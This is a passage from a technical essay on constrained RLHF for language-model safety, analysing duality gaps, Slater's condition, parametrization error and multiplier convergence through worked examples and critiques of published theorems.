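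$$\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only maximizer. It is known as the Gibbs policy, after the distribution of the same form in statistical physics. Averaging what remains over prompts gives the dual function:

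$$d(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\Big].$$

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the same expression from a classical identity of Donsker and Varadhan, and minimize it before they train the model. The expression does not depend on the policy. It is computed from averages over responses that a developer can sample from the reference model and score without any training.

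*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calculates that $d'(\lambda)$ is minus the expected value of $c$ under $\pi_\lambda$, and that $d''(\lambda)$ is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by $\beta$. A variance cannot be negative, so raising the multiplier never raises the expected cost. If the policy for $\lambda=0$ already meets the limit, then 0 is the optimal multiplier. Otherwise, if $d$ has a minimum at a finite $\lambda$, the expected cost there equals the limit.

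Sampling from the Gibbs policy is hard. Each extra point of $r-\lambda c$ multiplies a response's weight by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, and computing the exact probability of the next token would require a sum over every possible continuation. The formula describes the target of training, which a network still has to learn to approximate.

### Reading the policy off the multiplier

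In a general CMDP, as the two-state agent showed, other policies can match the optimal policy's Lagrangian value at the best multiplier $\lambda^\star$. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a reason to expect such ties. Maximizing the Lagrangian at $\lambda^\star$ is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum. The optimal policy for the constrained problem often has to randomize, and when it does, it achieves the same maximum.

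With the KL penalty, the only maximizer is the Gibbs policy, which is itself randomized. The optimal constrained policy must be a maximizer at $\lambda^\star$, so it must be $\pi_{\lambda^\star}$. Zhang and colleagues state this as a lemma for distribution space. This property is why searching for the multiplier is worthwhile in RLHF.

With several cost models, the multipliers may not be unique. Huang and colleagues show that the multipliers are unique if no weighted combination of the cost scores depends on the prompt alone. Two identical cost models don't meet this condition, since only the sum of their multipliers matters. The optimal policy is still unique in such cases.

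### A prompt with two responses

Suppose there is one prompt, and the reference model gives each of two responses with probability 1/2. Response A is harmful but useful, with reward 2 and cost 1. Response B has reward 0 and cost −1. Let $\beta=1$ and the limit on expected cost be 0.

If the model gives A with probability $p$, its expected cost is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, so the constraint is $p\le 1/2$. Without the constraint, the best policy gives A 88% of the time. The objective rises with $p$ up to that point, so the constrained optimum is $p=1/2$. The expected reward there is 1 and the KL penalty is 0, so the optimal value is 1.

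The dual route arrives at the same place. The dual function is

$$d(\lambda)=\log\frac{e^{2-\lambda}+e^{\lambda}}{2},$$

and the Gibbs policy gives A with probability $\sigma(2-2\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Probability of A | Expected cost | $d(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 27% | −0.46 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.76 | 1.43 |

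The minimum is at $\lambda^\star=1$, where $d=1$. The duality gap is zero, the constraint holds exactly, and the formula gives the policy directly. Every guarantee in this section holds, but the resulting policy is the unchanged reference model, which gives the harmful answer half the time. This is possible because the limit applies to an average, so the −1 for each safe answer offsets one harmful answer.

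At $\lambda=1$ both responses have the same net score, $r-\lambda c=1$. Without the KL penalty, every value of $p$ would therefore maximize the Lagrangian, just as every policy of the two-state agent did at its optimal multiplier. The penalty makes the maximizer unique, but the smaller $\beta$ is, the more sensitive the maximizer is to errors in $\lambda$. With $\beta=0.1$, the coefficient in Safe RLHF, the optimum is still $\lambda^\star=1$ and $p=1/2$, but the Gibbs policy gives A probability $\sigma\big((2-2\lambda)/0.1\big)$, which is 88% at $\lambda=0.9$. A 10% error in the multiplier therefore moves the policy as far from the optimum as leaving out the constraint did at $\beta=1$. Uniqueness lets us recover the optimal policy from the exact multiplier, but it doesn't ensure that an approximate multiplier gives a policy close to the optimum.

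### When Slater's condition is plausible

The usual defence of Slater's condition in RLHF is that a model can refuse. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives this justification, pointing to a language model that declines harmful questions and is less helpful as a result. Such a model also has to be a finite KL divergence away from the reference model, or its objective would be $-\infty$. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into token probabilities, gives every token a positive probability. A refusal is therefore always available, however rarely the reference model produces one. If the reference model refuses a prompt once in a million tries, always refusing it has a divergence of about 14, or a penalty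 of 1.4 points at $\beta=0.1$. (If the developer filters out some tokens, the argument applies to those that remain.)

I find this argument persuasive for a limit of 0, provided the cost model scores refusals as safe. It is weaker for a stricter limit, such as the −3 that Safe RLHF used in its last two rounds. If every refusal scored −2, the cost model would class them all as safe, but a model that always refused would still exceed the limit. Slater's condition would then require other responses that score low enough to bring the average below −3.

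A developer can check whether Slater's condition holds instead of assuming it. Latham and Moharrami's certificate takes the response with the best estimated score on the constrained objective for each prompt, averages these scores, and subtracts a bound on the estimation error. If the result exceeds the threshold, Slater's condition holds for the true objective. Their error bound relies on scores that are linear in a fixed set of features, and they warn that it does not automatically cover neural reward models trained end to end. A developer who takes the learned cost model at face value can run a rougher test without this bound, by sampling several responses per prompt, keeping the one with the lowest cost, and checking whether the average cost of the kept responses is below the limit by more than the sampling error.

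In the two-response example, the condition fails if we lower the limit to −1, because the only feasible policy then always answers B. Its value is $-\log 2\approx-0.69$, which comes entirely from the KL penalty. The dual function becomes $\log\big((e^{2-2\lambda}+1)/2\big)$, which falls towards −0.69 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it. The gap therefore still shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ grows. But every Gibbs policy gives A some probability, so no finite multiplier is optimal, and an algorithm that adjusts the multiplier would keep raising it forever.

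### Agents that act over several turns

All of this depends on the model choosing the entire response. An agent that calls tools or browses the web writes only part of the transcript, and the environment supplies the rest, often at random. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) points out that the probability of an episode is then the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities.

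Suppose the agent's only option is a tool call that returns a result worth 2 or 0 with equal probability. With $\beta=1$ and no constraint, the optimal value is 1. Applying the single-turn formula to the two possible transcripts would give $\log\big((e^2+1)/2\big)\approx1.43$, as though the agent could make the good result more likely.

The correct calculation works backwards from the last turn, using the Gibbs formula for the agent's choices and a plain average for the environment's:

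$$Q_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)-\lambda c_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_h(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q_h(s,a)/\beta}\big].$$

Here $V_h(s)$ is the best achievable value from turn $h$ onward, and the optimal policy at that turn is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_h(s,a)/\beta}$. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives a recursion of this kind for models that solve mathematics problems with external tools, and *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses one for web agents. Both have an ordinary reward in place of $r-\lambda c$. *Q♯* (2025) notes that ordinary language-model training is the special case with deterministic transitions. The average over next states then disappears, and the recursion reduces to the single-turn formula.

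For these agents, the proof that the duality gap is zero does use occupancy measures. It still works with the KL penalty because the penalty is convex in the occupancy measure, and *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* restates strong duality for regularized CMDPs using the same argument. So the gap stays zero under Slater's condition, as long as the environment follows fixed probabilities and the state includes any history those probabilities depend on. The policy can also still be recovered from the multiplier, since each turn has a single best action distribution in every state the agent can reach.

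However, the dual function is much harder to evaluate. A single turn needs only one batch of scored reference responses. With a random environment, the averages over actions and outcomes are nested, and estimating them requires a model or simulator of how the environment would respond to each action. The constraint may also fit the task less well. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) objects that a CMDP limits expected total cost, whereas an agent with a spending budget has to stay within it on each request.

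## Strong duality when the policy is a neural network

The proof that the duality gap is zero requires the average of any two allowed policies to also be an allowed policy. This holds when every response distribution is allowed. But a language model can produce only the distributions that some setting of its weights represents, and the average of two of these may not be one of them. The set of allowed policies is then not convex, and the duality gap can be greater than zero.

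### Two policies without a mixture

In the earlier example with two responses, A has reward 2 and cost 1, B has reward 0 and cost −1, $\beta=1$, and the cost limit is 0. If the model can only always answer A or always answer B, its KL divergence from the reference model is $\log 2\approx0.693$ either way.

| Policy | Objective | Cost | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.307 | 1 | $1.307-\lambda$ |
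| Always B | −0.693 | −1 | $-0.693+\lambda$ |

Only the second policy is feasible, so the constrained optimum is −0.693. The dual function is the higher of the two Lagrangians. Its minimum is 0.307, at $\lambda=1$, where they cross, so the duality gap is 1. When the model could use any distribution, the constrained optimum and the dual value were both 1.

No multiplier fixes this. The best policy is always A when $\lambda<1$ and always B when $\lambda>1$, so the dual function has a corner at its minimum, with slope −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Each slope is the negative of that policy's cost, and only an average of the two policies has a cost of zero. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, describe the same problem for machine learning in general, where without convexity the dual solution determines an average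 over several predictors that need not match any one of them.

A developer could close the gap by keeping both models and choosing between them with a fair coin toss for each query. The expected cost is then 0 and the average objective is $(1.307-0.693)/2=0.307$, the same as the dual value. This calculation applies the KL penalty to each model separately. If the penalty applies to the combined responses instead, it is zero, because the reference model also produces half A and half B. The value then rises to 1, the optimum over all distributions.

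Earlier methods for constrained classification return randomized predictors for this reason. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) consider this impractical because the developer has to store a growing collection of models. They add that randomizing makes decisions harder to explain. With a single constraint, however, two models are enough.

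A continuous family of policies can have the same gap. Real weights vary continuously, so with one prompt and two responses a network could settle at a probability of 1/2 without a coin flip. But suppose a model writes two tokens, each *a* or *b*, choosing *a* with probability $p_1$ for the first and, independently, with probability $p_2$ for the second. Let *aa* have reward 2 and cost 1, *bb* reward 0 and cost −1, and *ab* and *ba* each reward −10 and cost 0, with no KL penalty.

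The best distribution is half *aa* and half *bb*, with reward 1, but this model chooses its two tokens independently and cannot produce it. Its expected cost is $p_1+p_2-1$, and every feasible policy other than always *bb* has a negative expected reward, so the constrained optimum is 0. For a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is linear in each probability separately, so a deterministic policy maximizes it. Its value is $2-\lambda$ for *aa*, $\lambda$ for *bb* and −10 for the mixed responses. The maximum of these is smallest at $\lambda=1$, so the dual value is 1 and the duality gap is also 1. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, takes earlier tokens into account, so it would not fail in this way. The example shows only that continuous weights do not guarantee a zero gap.

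### A gap proportional to the approximation error

Paternain and colleagues address this problem in their Theorem 2. They call a family of policies $\varepsilon$-universal if, for every policy $\pi$, some setting of the weights gives a policy $\pi_\theta$ with

$$\max_s\int|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)|\,da\le\varepsilon.$$

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no actions in common. Let $P^\star$ be the constrained optimum over all policies, and $D_\theta^\star$ the dual value when only the network's policies are available. For bounded rewards and under Slater's condition, the theorem states that

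$$P^\star-\big(B_0+\|\lambda_\varepsilon^\star\|_1B\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ D_\theta^\star\ \le\ P^\star.$$

Here $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest magnitudes of the reward and the constraint signals, respectively. The multiplier $\lambda_\varepsilon^\star$ belongs to a slightly stricter problem, with each limit tightened by $B\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If an ideal policy meets the stricter limits, the network's approximation of it still meets the original ones. A lemma shows that, even with errors accumulating as the agent acts, the occupancy measure changes by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

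Paternain and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that has to cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When the agent had separate action probabilities for every position and they solved each inner problem exactly, the duality gap effectively vanished. They then grouped positions and made the agent use the same action probabilities throughout each group. Coarser groups produced larger gaps, and with very coarse groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

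The bound is infinite when $\gamma=1$, the usual setting in RLHF. Treating the whole response as one action removes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, but $\varepsilon$ then has to measure the error in the distribution over complete responses, and errors on individual tokens can add up. If each next-token distribution is off by 0.001, the distribution over 500-token responses can be off by as much as 0.5.

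Paternain and colleagues also concede that most networks used in reinforcement learning are not universal in their sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action. Language models output a probability for every token, so this limitation does not apply to them. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves a similar linear bound for constrained learning in general, and *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) adopts such a bound for language models that write database queries.

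### The theorems for language models

The most complete analysis for constrained RLHF comes from Zhang and colleagues, who published it at NeurIPS 2025. They assume that for any response distribution $\pi$ there is a setting of the weights $\theta$ such that, for every prompt $x$,

$$\|\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)-\pi(\cdot\mid x)\|_1\le\nu_1,$$

$$\big|D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big|\le\nu_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

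The parametrization gap $\nu$ is the larger of the two constants. As before, let $c$ be the cost minus the limit, and let $M$ be the largest absolute value $r$ or $c$ can take. With one constraint, all four theorems involve $K(\lambda)=M+\beta+M\lambda$. Let $P_\theta^\star$ be the best feasible value the network can reach.

| Theorem | What it limits | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network's duality gap, $D_\theta^\star-P_\theta^\star$ | $K(\lambda_\nu^\star)\,\nu$ |
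| 2 | How far $D_\theta^\star$ is below or above $P^\star$ | $K(\lambda_\theta^\star)\,\nu$ below, $K(\lambda_\nu^\star)\,\nu$ above |
| 3 | Constraint error after training at $\lambda_\theta^\star$ | $2\sqrt{(L_D+L_D^2/\mu)\,K(\lambda_\theta^\star)\,\nu}$ |
| 4 | Constraint error after training at $\lambda^\star$ | $\sqrt{2L_D\,K(\lambda^\star)\,\nu}$ |

The multiplier $\lambda^\star$ minimizes the dual function of the problem over all distributions, and $\lambda_\theta^\star$ minimizes the network's own dual function. $\lambda_\nu^\star$ is the optimal multiplier for the problem over all distributions when the limit is tightened by $M\nu$. The constraint error is the difference between the network's expected cost and that of the ideal policy. $L_D$ bounds the curvature of the dual function over all distributions from above, and $\mu$ is the curvature of that function at $\lambda^\star$.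 This curvature is the average within-prompt variance of the cost, divided by $\beta$. Theorems 3 and 4 also bound the error in the objective by roughly the multiplier times the constraint error, plus a term of order $\nu$.

Theorems 1 and 2 require a network policy that beats the limit by more than $M\nu$. The model with only two policies has $\nu=1$ and $M=2$, so it would need a margin above 2, but its best margin is 1. Its duality gap therefore does not contradict the theorems. Li and colleagues likewise impose a separate Slater condition on the network's policies. Beating the limit by more than $M\nu$ seems a modest demand for a real model with a small $\nu$, because always refusing is one of the simplest behaviours for a network to represent.

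Theorems 3 and 4 add two conditions. First, the dual function must curve upwards in a region around $\lambda^\star$ that contains $\lambda_\theta^\star$. Second, some distribution must satisfy the constraint strictly even after the limit shifts to the costs that the trained policies reach.

The value error is of order $\nu$, but the constraint error is of order $\sqrt\nu$, which is much larger when $\nu$ is small. The square root arises because, near the Lagrangian's maximum, a small change in the policy lowers the Lagrangian only in proportion to the square of the change. In the two-response example with all distributions allowed and $\lambda=1$, giving A 51% of the time lowers the Lagrangian by 0.0002 and raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.02. Giving A 60% of the time lowers the Lagrangian by 0.02 and raises the expected cost to 0.2. A policy can therefore be nearly optimal in value and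 still violate the limit by a noticeable amount.

### How small the parametrization gap would have to be

Suppose, for example, that costs and rewards lie between −20 and 20, so $M=20$, with $\beta=0.1$ and all multipliers equal to 1. If the cost variance within a prompt is at most 25, then $L_D=25/0.1=250$ and $K=40.1$.

| $\nu$ | Bound on value gap | Bound on constraint error (Theorem 4) |
|---|---|---|
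| 0.05 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 0.02 | 3.2 |
| 0.00005 | 0.002 | 1 |

At $\nu=0.05$, the theorem allows the network's expected cost to exceed the ideal policy's by 32 points. If the ideal policy has an expected cost at the limit of 0, this guarantees nothing, because the cost cannot exceed 20. Limiting this excess to one point requires a $\nu$ of about 0.00005. A developer who tried to achieve that for 500-token responses by controlling each token separately would need next-token errors of about one in ten million.

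Theorem 3 gives a weaker guarantee than Theorem 4. Since $\mu$ cannot exceed $L_D$, its bound is at least twice as large for the same multiplier, or at least 63 points at $\nu=0.05$. A larger KL coefficient lowers the Theorem 4 bound, from 32 points to about 10 at $\beta=1$ and $\nu=0.05$, but it also keeps the model closer to the reference model.

These values are, if anything, generous. Zhang and colleagues plot the safety scores from Safe RLHF's cost model on an axis from −50 to 30. With $M=50$, a one-point guarantee would need a $\nu$ of about 0.00002. A large upper bound is not evidence of a large error. Zhang and colleagues report experiments in which trained models satisfied their constraints closely, but the theorem would not explain those results.

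### Whether anyone can measure it

The theorems leave $\nu$ as an unspecified constant. Zhang and colleagues build on work on supervised learning by Elenter and colleagues, who say that determining the exact value of $\nu$ is generally not straightforward. This is partly because $\nu$ describes the worst case over all possible policies. Measuring how closely a network imitated one target in a training run does not show that it could imitate every other target equally well.

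A counting argument proves that the assumption fails for small $\nu$ if it has to hold for every possible prompt. Pick two responses for each of $N$ prompts, and consider the $2^N$ policies that always give the same one of the two responses to each prompt. No distribution is closer than 1 to both responses, so if $\nu$ were below 1, each of these policies would need its own setting of the weights. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ settings. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens alone, so there are far more policies than settings. Hence $\nu$ is at least 1, while the distance between two policies is at most 2.

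The proofs require much less than the full assumption, because they apply it only to the Gibbs policies at $\lambda^\star$, $\lambda_\theta^\star$ and $\lambda_\nu^\star$ and average the resulting errors over prompts. The network therefore only has to approximate these three policies on average over the training distribution, which the counting argument does not rule out. All three are reweighted versions of the reference model, which the network represents exactly before training begins, although the reweighting can still be drastic at $\beta=0.1$.

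Under the weaker condition, a network can have an average error of 0.05 while being completely wrong on 2.5% of prompts and perfect on the rest. The theorems would still limit its average cost, but they would imply nothing about its behaviour on that 2.5%. A uniform condition rules this out. It also suits an agent that acts over several turns, because the states it reaches depend on its policy, so there is no fixed distribution over which to average. *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning* (2020) also begins with an average over inputs, but then adopts a stricter condition to bound the gap.

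For a single Gibbs policy, a developer could try to measure the error directly. The formula for the dual function gives the best possible value of the Lagrangian at $\lambda^\star$, and subtracting the trained model's value gives its shortfall. The argument behind Theorem 4 bounds the constraint error by $\sqrt{2L_D\times\text{shortfall}}$. With the illustrative values, an error of one point corresponds to a shortfall of 0.002, so the estimate would have to be extremely precise. At low $\beta$, a few rare, high-scoring responses can dominate the dual function, and a sample that misses them makes the shortfall look too small.

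Elenter and colleagues point out that the network can also be compared with a smaller set of policies, as small as the convex hull of those it can represent, meaning all random mixtures of them. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Everywhere Learning* that the duality gap is small when a class of models approximates its convex hull well. A single network then has to approximate a random mixture of several. Comparing with the hull is enough for a bound like Theorem 1, but the Gibbs policies may lie outside it, so Theorems 3 and 4 would need new proofs.

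### The duality claim in Constrained DPO

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) appear to avoid the parametrization gap in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, Constrained DPO, alternates between training a language model with DPO on the combined score $r-\lambda c$ and adjusting $\lambda$. In Proposition 1, they assert strong duality for $\pi_\theta$, the notation for a policy with weights $\theta$, without mentioning an approximation error.

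To show that the objective is concave, the proof treats the probabilities of the possible responses to a prompt as separate variables $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and differentiates the objective twice with respect to them. The result is a diagonal matrix whose entries $-\beta/\pi_i$ are all negative, so the objective is concave in the probabilities. This is correct, but it is the distribution-space result from the previous section, since the proof never differentiates with respect to $\theta$.

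The objective need not be concave in the weights. In the two-response example, let a single weight $\theta$ set the probability of A to $\sigma(\theta)$. The unconstrained objective then has slope $(2-\theta)\,\sigma(\theta)(1-\sigma(\theta))$. The objective is nearly flat for very negative $\theta$, becomes steeper as $\theta$ increases, and levels off at its maximum at $\theta=2$. Its second derivative at $\theta=-2$ is about 0.21, so it is not concave there.

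This does not create a duality gap in the example, because $\sigma(\theta)$ can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network can represent every mixture. Non-concavity in the weights does not create a gap by itself. The gap depends on which distributions the network can represent, which Liu and colleagues do not examine. Their proposition is sound if $\pi_\theta$ stands for an arbitrary response distribution, but it does not establish strong duality for the Llama 2 model they train.

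Their Slater condition also contains a slip. It requires a policy with $J_c(\bar\pi)\le\epsilon$ for some positive $\epsilon$, where $J_c$ is the expected cost minus the limit. A policy that violates the limit can satisfy this condition, so the right-hand side should be $-\epsilon$.

Other work on constrained alignment is more cautious. Li and colleagues claim the convex-concave structure only for distributions and note that a neural network may not be able to reach the exact optimum. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* leaves the extension to parametrized policies for future work because the problem can become non-convex.

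### What expressive networks settle

The usual reply is that large networks are expressive enough for the gap not to matter. Elenter and colleagues cite the classical result that a network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so a large enough network can achieve any positive $\nu$. Paternain and colleagues conclude that there is "(almost) no price to pay" for parametrizing the policy.

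This does answer the counterexample with two policies. A larger network could reproduce the coin toss by running both models internally and weighting each by how likely it was to have written the text so far. More generally, this shows that using neural networks does not in itself make the duality gap persist as they grow.

But the approximation result concerns a fixed target and a network that can grow. A developer has a network of fixed size, and the result gives neither that network's $\nu$ nor the number of extra weights needed to bring $\nu$ down to 0.00005. More data would not lower $\nu$ either, a point Rahimi and colleagues make about earlier guarantees that fix a single class of models. If the developer trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, then $\nu$ depends on what the adapter can achieve, which may be far less than the full network can. Even if suitable weights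 exist, finding them for a given $\lambda$ is a separate problem.

A developer can bound the duality gap of a trained model without relying on expressiveness or knowing $\nu$. Suppose training has found the network's best policy for some $\lambda$, and this policy beats the limit by $s$. The policy is feasible, so $P_\theta^\star$ is at least its objective, $J_r$. Its Lagrangian is $J_r+\lambda s$, and $D_\theta^\star$ is at most that. Therefore

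$$D_\theta^\star-P_\theta^\star\le\lambda s.$$

In the model with two policies, always answering B at $\lambda=1$ has $s=1$, and the bound equals the gap. Constrained DPO provides a realistic case. Liu and colleagues evaluated their models on 2,000 test prompts with five responses each, against a cost limit of 0. The model trained at $\lambda=0.4$ had an average cost of −0.58 and an average reward of 4.26. If DPO found the best weights for that multiplier, the duality gap was at most about $0.4 \times 0.58 \approx 0.23$ reward points, subject to sampling error. At $\lambda=1$ the average cost was −9.47, so the bound is 9.47, which is too loose to be useful. Any shortfall in training adds to these bounds.

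## Convergence and oscillation of the multiplier

A small duality gap means a good multiplier exists, but training still has to find it and end with a policy that fits it. Several theorems cover this search, but their guarantees apply to different policies, and they assume more about each training step than anyone has shown for PPO.

### What dual descent guarantees

The earlier bound on the number of dual-descent updates, $\|\lambda_0-\lambda^\star\|^2/(2\eta\varepsilon)$, comes from Theorem 3 of Paternain and colleagues. If training comes within $\delta$ of the highest Lagrangian the network can reach at every multiplier, the dual value after that many updates is above $P^\star$ by at most

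$$\frac{\eta B}{2}+\delta+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\varepsilon$ is the chosen accuracy and, with one constraint, $B$ is the square of the largest possible violation. If violations can reach 20 points, a step size of 0.01 contributes 2 reward points to the error. Starting from $\lambda=0$, with an optimal multiplier of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 500 updates, and each update requires a complete reinforcement learning run. Smaller steps reduce the error but require more runs.

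The assumption about $\delta$ is hard to check, because a reward curve that levels off may have reached only a local maximum. Even a small $\delta$ allows the policy to be far from the Gibbs policy. With the KL penalty, a policy that falls short of the best Lagrangian by $\delta$ has an average divergence of $\delta/\beta$ from the Gibbs policy. For $\delta=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is 0.5, which allows an average $L_1$ distance of up to 1 between the two response distributions, where 2 means no overlap.

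The final policy can be far off even when $\delta$ is zero. In the earlier example with two responses, the best policy gives the harmful answer A half the time. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training is exact at every multiplier. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier settles at 1, as it should. With a step size of 0.3, it ends up jumping between about 0.87 and 1.13, and the policy alternates between giving answer A 93% and 7% of the time. The dual value stays within 0.07 of the optimum, well inside the 0.15 that the theorem's first term allows. (Theorem 3 does not formally include a KL penalty, but this part of its argument needs only a convex dual function.)

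The multiplier converges only if its step size is below $2\beta$ divided by the variance of the cost, a limit of 0.2 here. With a variance of 25, the limit would be 0.008. So the KL penalty removes the oscillation if training is exact and the steps are small enough, but a weaker penalty requires smaller steps.

Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that fully training the policy before every multiplier update may take too much computation. The usual alternative is to update the policy and the multiplier in parallel. Existing proofs for this approach require the policy to learn much faster than the multiplier changes, so that the multiplier is effectively constant while the policy learns. In the grid experiment with two bridges, Paternain and colleagues also tried a single policy-gradient step per multiplier update. The duality gap shrank more slowly than with exact training, and their theory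 predicts that it gets close to zero but does not reach it.

Safe RLHF is a parallel method of this kind. Li and colleagues note that such methods have no guarantee for the final policy, even when the policy can be any distribution over responses.

### The average policy and the final policy

Many convergence theorems describe the average iterate, the average over all the policies in a run. Li and colleagues use a standard example to show how this can differ from the last iterate. One player chooses $x$ to maximize $\sigma xy$, while the other chooses $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\alpha$ at the same time,

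$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\sigma y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\alpha\sigma x_t.$$

The matrix for this update has eigenvalues $1\pm i\alpha\sigma$. Their imaginary part makes the point $(x,y)$ rotate around the solution, and their magnitude, $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}$, is greater than 1, so the point also moves outward. With $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, or by a factor of 145 over 1,000 steps.

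The average can still converge, because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel. Starting at a distance of 1 from the solution, after 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the last point is 1.65 away, while the average is within 0.03. Small steps are still necessary, because with a fixed step size and no bounds on $x$ and $y$, the spiral eventually grows so large that the average diverges too.

Li and colleagues conclude that constrained RLHF can also fail to converge in the last iterate, even with a KL penalty. That is possible, but the example omits the penalty, which damps the rotation. Subtracting $\beta x^2/2$ from the first player's objective changes the squared magnitude of the eigenvalues to $1-\alpha\beta+\alpha^2\sigma^2$ (as long as the motion still rotates). This is below 1 when $\alpha<\beta/\sigma^2$, so the last iterate spirals inward and converges if the step size is small enough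 relative to the penalty.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* proves an average guarantee for PD-DPO. The method first trains a model on helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. Then, in each of $K$ rounds, it trains a policy on harmfulness comparisons for the current multiplier, and people judge whether responses sampled from that policy are safe. The method estimates the average cost from these judgements and adjusts the multiplier, which it keeps between zero and a fixed ceiling. It returns one of the $K$ policies, chosen uniformly at random.

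For this random choice, the theorem bounds both the lost reward and the constraint violation by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt K$ plus a statistical error. A developer has to train four times as many policies to halve the first term. The proof covers response distributions of the Gibbs form, not neural networks.

The statistical error is a bigger obstacle for text. The theorem treats the score of every prompt-response pair as a separate unknown, so comparing two responses provides no information about a third. A response missing from the preference data contributes at least $C_{\max}$, the largest cost any response can have, to the violation bound. Almost every long response a language model writes is missing from the data, so the bound allows nearly the largest possible violation, however large $K$ is.

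Even a tight guarantee about the average over a run's models would not apply to a single released model. In the two-response example with the large step, a model drawn at random from the run meets the limit on average, but half the draws give a model that produces the harmful answer 93% of the time. Averaging the models' weights is not equivalent to drawing a new model for every query, because the averaged network does not generally produce the average of the models' response distributions.

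The agent described by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keeps updating its multiplier while it acts. It needs only one policy, because the policy receives the multiplier as an extra input. A chatbot built this way could answer the same question more or less strictly depending on recent traffic, and it would need a reliable cost measurement during use.

### Optimistic updates and the last iterate

Simultaneous updates rotate because each player responds to where the other player was. An optimistic update corrects for this by extrapolating. It replaces the current gradient $g_t$ with

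$$2g_t-g_{t-1}=g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1}),$$

on the assumption that the gradient will keep changing as it just did. In the example with $\sigma=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the distance from the solution then shrinks by 0.5% per step instead of growing by 0.5%. After 1,000 steps it is about 0.6% of its starting value.

Moskovitz and colleagues applied this idea to CMDPs in ReLOAD (2023), short for reinforcement learning with optimistic ascent-descent, to obtain last-iterate convergence. Li and colleagues developed a version for constrained RLHF. At each step, their method predicts the next policy from the previous multiplier and the next multiplier from the previous policy, then uses these predictions to make the actual updates. An extra KL term keeps each new policy close to the last one.

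When any response distribution is allowed, the final policy and multiplier provably approach the optimum at a geometric rate, meaning a bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof requires Slater's condition, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least $p_{\min}>0$. Developers need this kind of guarantee because it applies to the last model in the run.

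For neural networks, the result is weaker. The final policy only reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on an error term that includes

$$(\eta_\theta+\beta)\Big(1+\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\Big)\frac{C\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}}{p_{\min}}.$$

Here $\eta_\theta$ controls the policy's step size, $C$ measures how sensitive the policy is to its weights, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the average error in each weight update. The term grows roughly as $1/p_{\min}^2$. With about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, at least one has a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, so the approximation error is multiplied by at least $10^{940}$. Larger batches reduce $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, but not nearly enough to offset this factor.

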